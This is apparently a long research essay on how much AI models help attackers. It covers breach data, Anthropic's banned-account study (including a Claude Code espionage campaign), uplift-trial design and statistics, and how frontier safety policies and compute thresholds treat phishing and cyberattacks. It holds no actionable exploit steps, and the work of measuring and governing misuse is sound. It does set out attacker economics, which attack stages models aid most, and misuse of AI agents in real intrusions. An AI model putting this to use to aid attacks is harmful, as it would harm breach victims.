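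A model that does better at the later steps of an attack can also lead attackers to make more attempts. If a completed attack brings in $1,000, the average attempt is worth $5 with the weak model and $50 with the frontier model. An attacker who pays $20 per attempt would keep going only with the frontier model. A gap mainly at the later steps is realistic, since models in AISI's 32-step simulation differed less at the early steps than at the later ones.

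An attacker with a weak model could try to make up for it with more attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how well this would succeed against a target with several layers of defence. If there are k independent defences and each fails with probability q, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability q^k. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

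1 − (1 − q^k)^N.

If a defender has ten layers of defence that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. To keep the risk that low against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, the defender needs about 25 layers, only 15 more.

Skill has a much larger effect in the same formula. If a better model doubles the chance of beating each defence, from 43 to 86 percent, the chance of beating all ten in one attempt rises 1,024-fold (2^10), from about 1 in 4,600 to better than 1 in 5. An attacker with the weaker model would need more than a thousand attempts to have the same chance.

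Those attempts would also have to differ from one another. Lohn points out that worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) repeat the same attack, so their attempts against a given target usually all fail or all succeed.

Attackers do far better if they can learn from their failures and keep using a way past each defence once they have found it. In Lohn's example, such an attacker needs about 285 attempts on average to get past 15 defences that each fail 5 percent of the time. An attacker who had to beat all 15 at once would almost never succeed. However, every attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. If the defender detects 5 percent of attempts and then repairs everything, each attacker has about a 1 in 2 million chance of finishing undetected, and the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is less than 5 percent.

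Real defences are not independent or equally strong, and Lohn presents the model as a starting point for debate. The model still suggests that making many attempts works best against targets with few defences, such as individuals and small firms, while well-defended targets require skill.

### What Verizon found

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. For its analysis of AI, Verizon worked with Anthropic, which had banned some accounts for using Claude in cyberattacks. The researchers matched the account holders' requests to the attack techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue.

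Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known malware example. The median technique had 55 known examples. Insurance Journal quotes Verizon as concluding that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". In the harm formula, that means more attempts with familiar methods.

The 2.5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it has no baseline. A technique that appears in at most one known piece of malware is rare by definition, so attackers without AI probably use such techniques just as rarely. The figure also measures how new the techniques are, not how many attacks took place, how many succeeded or how much victims lost.

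A dangerous attack can consist entirely of familiar techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the accounts it banned, describes an espionage group that the company stopped in November 2025. The group gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, access to free security-testing tools and let it carry out many stages of the attack by itself. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used 30 catalogued techniques, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many. The group differed from them in how it linked the techniques together, which the catalogue does not record.

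Verizon's breach data also end several months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* quotes Verizon's warning that its assessment of AI "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

The report gives some reason to expect more successful attacks even with familiar methods. Exploiting software flaws became the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31 percent of breaches. The median time organisations took to completely fix flaws known to be exploited rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026), says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. If so, attackers have several more weeks to use each flaw, without needing a better exploit. But these breach figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that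 didn't.

### The banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of that period to 56.1 percent in the second.

Spear phishing and other commodity techniques were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. But two later steps in the attack, stealing passwords from a compromised machine and logging in to other machines remotely, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a network), but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

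Over the year, requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6 percent, while requests related to finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent. We would expect this if phishing had become routine and capable models had become more valuable for later steps of an attack than for phishing. It doesn't show that phishing is saturated, because the study recorded what people asked for, not whether their attacks worked.

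The security company SOCRadar, using Verizon's version of the data, reports that phishing still made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, while exploitation made up 32 percent.

The two reports give different numbers of accounts, but they largely describe the same people. Verizon's version covers 793 accounts from March 2025 to February 2026, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data and then extended its own study to 12. The extra month probably explains the other 39 accounts and the small change in the median number of techniques per account, from 15 to 16. The reports therefore can't independently confirm each other.

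The number of observations is harder to reconcile. Verizon's chart of known malware examples has 9,897 observations, and Anthropic's study has 13,873. At an average of about 17 observations per account, 39 more accounts would explain only about 650 of the difference. Verizon probably left out techniques that it could not match to known malware.

Munera also reports that fewer than 1 percent of Verizon's 793 accounts were rated high or critical risk, so the rise in "medium or higher" is almost entirely a shift from low to medium. About a third of accounts were rated medium or higher in the first half and just over half were in the second, so the line between low and medium must fall near the middle of the scores. A modest rise in the typical score could have moved many accounts above that line.

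The study is also limited by which accounts Anthropic could include. They had to belong to Claude users it had caught, with enough detail to identify their techniques. Attackers who run small models on their own machines, as Czybik and colleagues assume a careful phisher would, don't appear, so the study is poorly suited to showing how much harm small models do. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk scores.

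The score adds points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who builds working malware would score highly even without a known victim. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it does not estimate harm. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so it is zero if either is zero. The average score can therefore rise while losses rise, fall or stay the same.

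The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Techniques such as lateral movement carry the most weight in the scoring, so people who use them unsurprisingly score higher. Guru and colleagues checked that the ranking hardly changes when they leave out technical skill, but this check does not test the weights given to particular techniques.

### Does risk rise with the frontier?

Rare catastrophes provide the best argument that harm can keep growing when success rates do not. The invented figures below compare a common fraud with an attack on a power grid.

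| Invented attack | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, today | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $5 million |
| Fraud, with three times as many attempts | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $15 million |
| Grid attack, weak model | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Grid attack, frontier model | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |

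In this example, the frontier model adds far more expected loss than the extra fraud does, even though the grid attack would succeed only about once a century. Weak attackers can't easily match that loss by attacking more often, because a power grid should have many layers of defence. The profit condition gives little protection either. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want something other than money, and a government that wants to cut off an enemy's electricity does not need to profit from the attack.

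Breach statistics can't refute this argument. If one success is expected per century, even a perfectly accurate ten-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such attack. The statistics don't support the argument either. Its conclusion depends on the hundredfold increase in the success rate, which nobody has measured for a real power grid. Tests on browsers and simulated networks have found large differences between models, but other factors, such as the need for inside knowledge or physical access, could limit an attack on a grid. The espionage campaign is the closest real case, but Guru and colleagues do not report how much damage it did or whether a weaker model could have carried it out.

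The best argument on the other side is that attacks behind routine losses often take little skill. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws they should have known attackers were already using. Criminals who choose their tools by profit will use a cheap model if it is good enough, especially since the provider of a frontier model may ban them. On this view, losses from fraud and ordinary intrusions depend mainly on the price of attacks, the number of criminals and how well victims defend themselves, and a new frontier model would not directly change any of these.

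Ordinary methods can also cause enormous losses, because the severity of an attack depends on what the victim has to lose as well as on the attacker's skill. Munera mentions the ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which halted production for five weeks and did £1.9 billion of damage, but does not suggest that AI played any part.

This argument is strong for phishing and for break-ins through old, unpatched flaws. It is weaker for attacks with later steps that small models still fail at. It could also weaken over time, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months on cyber tasks. Routine losses could therefore follow frontier capability after a delay, even if the newest model has no effect on them at release.

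The two arguments conflict most directly over ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies. These attacks are routine, but a single one can cost millions, and they require work inside the network after the first break-in. If small models learn to do that work reliably, attempts, success rates and losses could all rise. But better models may make much less difference if criminals succeed often enough with existing tools, or if too few victims pay.

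## How should an uplift study treat a saturated attack?

An uplift study of a saturated attack should report each group's success rate, because the difference between the groups will be close to zero however dangerous the attack is. It should also list the tools the comparison group had, include enough people to rule out a difference that matters, and measure speed, cost and progress as well as success.

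### What the difference between two groups measures

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials that compared access to a model with no access. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

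An uplift of zero means that people did equally well without the model, but the attack may still be harmful and the model may still have done some of the work. A trial of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) illustrates this. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose one person from each pair to use Claude Code, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

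All 40 people broke into the outer part of the network, so the uplift for that step was zero. The 20 with the model had begun by delegating the whole job to it, but the other 20 got in without it. Further inside, 13 of the 20 people with the model demonstrated a weakness on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. If the trial had ended at the first break-in, it would have missed this uplift of 50 percentage points.

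### Choosing a baseline

A comparison group always has some tools, and the uplift depends on which ones.

| Baseline | Tools of the comparison group | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Search engines and ordinary software | Everything AI adds |
| Today's tools | Whatever is already available, including free models | What this model adds |
| Fixed date | The best tools of, for example, 2023 | How much easier the attack has become since then |

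Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at an attack with the best tools of 2023, and five successive models each add 3 percentage points.

| Model | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

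If a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that added at least 5 points, comparing each model with the previous one would never trigger them, even after the success rate had more than doubled. Comparing each model with the fixed baseline would trigger them at the second model. A comparison with no AI would also show the rise, but it would include whatever the 2023 models already contributed. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called the danger of a shifting reference point a "boiling frog" problem.

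Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

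OpenAI's threshold for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats uses an older baseline, "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Amazon's cybersecurity threshold has a moving baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it requires material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If released models count as tools, each release raises the baseline for the next one.

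A fixed baseline, however, does not show how much a developer can still prevent. If anyone can already download the fourth model in the example, withholding the fifth prevents at most 3 of the 15 points. A study should therefore compare the new model with the fixed baseline, to show how far the danger has grown, and with the models already available, to show how much of that danger depends on the new model.

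The conditions of 2023 are also hard to recreate. People now have more practice with AI, and some of the comparison group may cheat. If a fifth of that group secretly used the new model and got its full benefit, the study would measure a true uplift of 15 points as 12. Researchers can still run an open-weight model from 2023 unchanged, but they can use a closed one only if its developer keeps it available.

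### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Because a small trial can easily miss a real difference, researchers should work out beforehand how many people they need. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 10 and 12 percent, the answer is about 3,800 people per group.

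A trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues found would have 55 people per group. From a baseline of 10 percent, it could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 31 percent. The number of people needed also depends on the choice of baseline. Distinguishing the fifth model in the example from the fourth (25 against 22 percent) would take about 3,100 people per group, while distinguishing it from the 2023 baseline would take about 100.

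Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a better model does not help. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

With a margin of 5 points, a confidence interval from −3 to +4 would establish equivalence. An interval from −8 to +12 would establish neither a difference nor equivalence. If the true success rate is 90 percent in both groups, a study needs about 620 people per group for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence. Even the perfect tie in Yu and colleagues' trial doesn't establish it, because when 20 out of 20 people succeed, the true rate could still be as low as about 83 percent.

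The equivalence margin has to suit the attack. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for an attack that works 90 percent of the time, but it would hide a tenfold increase from 0.1 to 1 percent. When successes are rare, it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio. Two groups that both score zero can also pass an equivalence test, even though an attack that never succeeds isn't saturated, so the test is useful only alongside the success rates.

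*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends instead describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can explain why a model helped, which a success rate can't. But they can't show whether an attack is saturated, because saturation is a claim about the size of a difference.

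*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating the size of an effect, with a confidence interval, instead of using a yes-or-no test. This suits a saturated attack because the interval shows which differences the data rule out. The guidelines also set a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which would raise the required group size from 3,800 people to about 6,500.

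### A floor in the biology laboratory

The largest randomised trial of AI help with laboratory biology found no uplift on its main outcome, but almost all the participants failed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks for a series of tasks. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

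The main outcome was whether participants completed all three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, the tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This is a floor, unlike the ceiling in the penetration-testing trial, so a better model might still make a large difference.

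The trial also had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the rate without AI was only 6.6 percent. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

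Other measures favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and significant (79.7 against 62.5 percent), but excluding people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that randomisation creates. When Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

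A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but its estimate fits the rest of the data better than a conclusion of no effect.

METR (2026), a research organisation that helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. Lower estimates are reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models. It would be a mistake to extend them to later models, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

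Estimates of risk also need not rise in proportion to uplift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

Novices gained much more on biology tasks that they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. These tasks left room for models to help, but getting an experiment to work takes much more than answering such questions correctly.

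METR estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial large enough to tell 10 percent from 12 percent would cost about $95 million. The real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but few organisations could afford to measure such small differences in a laboratory trial.

### A cyber trial and its sequel

RAND's trial of 157 people, which AISI commissioned, also had a floor effect. Half the participants had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder of the three attack chains, with or without the tools.

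On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. RAND says its uplift estimates for whole attacks are generally not statistically significant. An 18-point uplift would be large if real, but the trial was too small to measure it well. Detecting a rise from 30 to 48 percent, for example, would have taken about 110 people per group, more than the trial had even with all skill levels combined.

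Safeguards may have reduced the uplift. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on, while Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off. An attacker with an open-weight model may face no refusals, so results from one kind of trial can't simply replace results from the other.

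The floor effect disappeared within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. Participants in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. Anyone who had taken the earlier null result as evidence that AI doesn't help with such attacks would soon have been wrong.

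### What to measure when success is flat

Time is the easiest outcome to add. In the laboratory trial, people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, by a method that also accounts for those who never succeeded. RAND compared only people who finished, and found that novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, though this was not statistically significant. Comparing only finishers can understate AI's benefit, because if AI helps slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, they lower the AI group's average speed.

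To measure cost and the number of targets, a study can give each person a fixed budget and count successes. Suppose an attack works 90 percent of the time with or without AI, but each attempt takes four hours by hand and one hour with a model. In a 40-hour week, a person would succeed in 9 of 10 attempts by hand, or 36 of 40 with the model. A study that allowed each person only one attempt would find no uplift.

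In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with the model found weaknesses on an average of 5.7 machines, compared with 2.55 for those without it. A few people can dominate averages and totals, though. The group with the model made 505 attempts on off-limits targets, compared with 8 in the other group, but four people made 87 percent of the 505. The medians, 5.5 with the model and 0 without it, better describe the typical participant.

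A study can measure the skill an attack requires by recruiting people at several skill levels. If experts nearly always succeed, a study of experts will have little room to detect uplift, even if AI makes the attack possible for thousands of novices. In the penetration-testing trial, people with the model did better on average, but the highest score went to someone without it. The model increased the number of people who could do well without raising the best performance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have yet to settle how to define uplift when a model gives many novices a little help instead of giving one attacker a lot.

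Counting steps can reveal progress when almost nobody finishes. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a study of 38 novices who made 101 attempts at cyber tasks. Those who had AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). But an extra step matters little if nobody can complete the next one. RAND recommends concentrating on the bottlenecks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

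Later steps are also harder to study because the participants who reach them are no longer a random sample. AI may have helped weaker participants get that far, which would make it look less useful on those steps. Researchers can avoid this by starting some participants partway through the attack, for example with a working login to the network, and randomly assigning AI access at that point.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

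Sperisen and colleagues' retest used newer models, but it also replaced a chat window with an agent that could run commands itself, and a person no longer did most of the work. We can't tell how much each change contributed. This is a serious gap, because handmade tools accounted for nearly all the success in Riegler and colleagues' experiment with a tiny model.

A factorial design, which tests every combination of model and scaffold, would fill it. These figures are invented.

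| Success rate | Chat window | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 20% | 45% |
| 2026 model | 25% | 80% |

Researchers who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a gain of 60 points and might credit it all to the newer model. In the full table, the newer model adds 5 points in a chat window, and the scaffold adds 25 points to the older model. The other 30 points appear only when the two are combined. If the attack were saturated, the two models would score nearly the same in both columns, however much the scaffold added.

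Human involvement can be a third factor. Yu and colleagues also ran their model alone once on the same network. It produced 22 findings, more than the average of 15.3 for people using it, but it never reached an internal machine, whereas 13 of those 20 people did. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that testing the model alone could miss what a person and a model can do together.

Each extra combination of model and scaffold requires more participants. Detecting a joint effect of the two takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from either one alone. METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants, but each group must still be large enough to show an effect.

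Automated runs are much cheaper than runs with human participants, so researchers could use them to fill most of the table and save the participants for the combinations where a person is likely to matter. The runs should cover many targets, because a thousand attacks on one server reveal little about other servers. Researchers must also reset each target between runs, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had left behind.

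## What do capability thresholds cover, and what do they leave out?

Most capability thresholds cover rare and severe harms, such as a new biological weapon or an attack on well-defended infrastructure. They leave out most common crime, including mass phishing, even when AI makes that crime cheaper. Developers defend this as a choice of scope. That defence is largely sound for attacks that any free model can carry out, but it is weaker when a model gives a little help to very many attackers.

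### From threat model to safeguard

Under a threshold policy, the developer describes how a model could lead to serious harm (the threat model), tests the model for the abilities needed to cause that harm, decides whether the results cross a line set in advance (the trigger), and then applies safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Nvidia, xAI and Cohere.

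Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the resulting harm meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. The three areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

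OpenAI first runs automated tests and checks the results against scores it chose beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

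On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the hacking ability of its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. The main advantage of a threshold over waiting for evidence of harm is that a company can act on test results, as OpenAI did here, before any outsider has used the model in an attack.

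### The wording, tested on a phishing campaign

The Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. It found two common triggers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help.

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to send a million tailored emails at 3 cents each, and one in ten recipients clicks, roughly as in the Braunschweig experiment. If one in 100 clicks leads to a loss of $500, the campaign costs $30,000 and takes $500,000 from 1,000 people. Would a model that made this possible cross the companies' thresholds?

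A phishing campaign would not meet the trigger for helping non-experts, because phishing is not a sophisticated attack. The trigger for autonomous attacks fits better, since software could do everything from finding addresses to collecting passwords. But most of the companies add conditions to that trigger that a phishing campaign does not meet.

| Company | What the model must do | Does the campaign qualify? |
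|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public tools allow | No |
| Anthropic (text since replaced) | Greatly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | No |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Probably not |
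| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network, exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread losses through "scaled long form fraud and scams" | Possibly, under the fraud trigger |
| Microsoft | At Medium level, help a low-skilled person with "low-level spoofing, phishing, or social engineering attacks" | Yes, but only at Medium |
| OpenAI | At High level, remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | On a literal reading, yes; in context, no |

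The campaign does not meet Amazon's test for two reasons. It uses no software flaw, and a new model would add little to what public tools can do, because free models can already write the emails.

Meta's fraud trigger comes closest to covering common crime, and it measures widespread damage rather than the skill of one attacker. Its phrase "long form" suggests romance and investment scams, which better models may still make more effective. A single deceptive email might not count.

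Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which could include many small losses added together. However, the attacks must be "high impact", and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale". Microsoft names phishing, but its two higher levels, High and Critical, concern disruptive attacks and the exploitation of major flaws.

OpenAI's High threshold seems to exclude phishing, although it could easily be read as covering it. Language models removed the main bottleneck in spear phishing, which was researching each target, and the framework describes the danger as an increase in "the volume of existing cyberattacks". But it limits severe harm to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gang that took $500,000 per campaign would have to run 400,000 campaigns to take $200 billion. OpenAI has also said that High means models that can attack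 well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give real help with complex and stealthy intrusions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, calls the High threshold vague, and the phishing example supports that complaint.

These wordings all emphasise difficult targets. According to the Forum, nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, as a major warning sign, and several mention hardened or fully updated systems. This emphasis focuses on the attacks where a better model makes the most difference, but it leaves out the easy targets on which small models already do well, such as Erdem's badly configured server and the many organisations in Verizon's data that had not fixed known flaws.

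Companies test models for phishing. The Forum's types of evaluation include simulated phishing and tests of whether a model can talk someone into opening a malicious attachment. But its list of strong signs that a model has crossed a threshold does not include writing deceptive messages. The list does include gathering information about a target, if the model does this significantly better than other available tools, which for tailored phishing already include small free models.

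### What the companies have changed since

The Forum published its comparison on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the new text no longer contains the cyber wording in the table. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a page updated on 2 December.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds, and none of them is for cyberattacks:

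| Threshold in version 3.4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training |
| New chemical and biological weapons | A substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automated research | Systems that replace or greatly speed up top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI |

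Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risk, which it describes as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with other harms through its usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do, and through research on AI's effects on society. Phishing therefore falls under the usage policy.

Anthropic still addresses cyberattacks outside its voluntary policy. To comply with California's SB 53, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and has its own capability tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, but approved security professionals can apply for three levels of wider access. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,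 reports that the company also postponed its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Readers therefore can't reliably infer which safeguards a customer will meet from a missing row in the voluntary policy.

The gap still matters for accountability, because when a company states its trigger in advance, outsiders can compare it with the test results and ask why the company did or did not act. Blocking most cyber work may protect people just as well, but version 3.4 gives outsiders no criteria for judging when Anthropic should tighten or relax those blocks. The compliance framework might set those criteria for severe cyberattacks, though SB 53 only requires it to address catastrophic risks.

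Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. OpenAI still used the April 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra that month.

The April 2025 version removed persuasion, a category relevant to fraud that earlier versions had tracked. OpenAI concluded that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions across society. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence campaigns.

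European rules take a different approach to manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that a developer must always assess. The definition includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting, which would arguably cover a million tailored phishing emails. The template's definition of cyber offence covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. But the code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, so it would not bind the maker of a small model that a phishing gang downloads.

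### What compute thresholds add

Compute thresholds decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. The EU's line is 10^25 training operations, and California's is 10^26.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 14 billion parameters, the size of the one that wrote the Braunschweig emails, would therefore need

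6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

operations to learn from 10 trillion tokens. That is about a twelfth of the EU figure and less than a hundredth of California's. Neither line would catch such a model, although it can write phishing emails that work.

Small models may also catch up on harder tasks. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Extra computation brings diminishing returns, so they expect models built on modest budgets to approach the abilities of the largest ones. A standard way to describe these returns is

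loss = E + k × C^(−a),

where loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, C is training computation, and E is the error that no amount of computation can remove. The constants k and a describe how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks.

In the table, a is 0.15, the small developer's removable error starts at 1, and the large developer has 100 times as much computation.

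| | Small developer's removable error | Large developer's removable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Both use 10,000 times more computation | 0.251 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| The small developer uses 10,000 times more, the large one a million times more | 0.251 | 0.063 | 0.188 |

By the last row, the large developer's lead in computation has grown from 100-fold to 10,000-fold, but its advantage in error has fallen by more than half. If abilities follow error closely, a fixed compute threshold will become worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

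The catch-up argument is weakest where it moves from prediction error to abilities. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that abilities improve as prediction error falls, but a small difference in general ability can decide whether a long or difficult attack works. On ExploitBench, for example, GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Claude Mythos Preview at triggering flaws, but only Mythos Preview went on to gain full control in the standard test. The formula also describes learning to predict text, while developers now train models extensively by rewarding success at tasks. The argument is therefore strong for short emails, where small models are already good enough, and much less certain for intrusions.

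Even so, training compute is a useful first filter. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Dangerous abilities have also tended to appear first in the most expensive models. An open-weight model first completed AISI's 32-step network attack three months after a closed frontier model did. A rule requiring tests only above a compute threshold would have covered the first models able to complete this attack, as long as the threshold was low enough.

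The Frontier Model Forum recommends using computation to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing them with a reference model to see whether their abilities have materially changed. METR's template uses computation in a similar way, with brief tests each time a model's effective training computation doubles. (Effective computation also counts improvements in training methods.)

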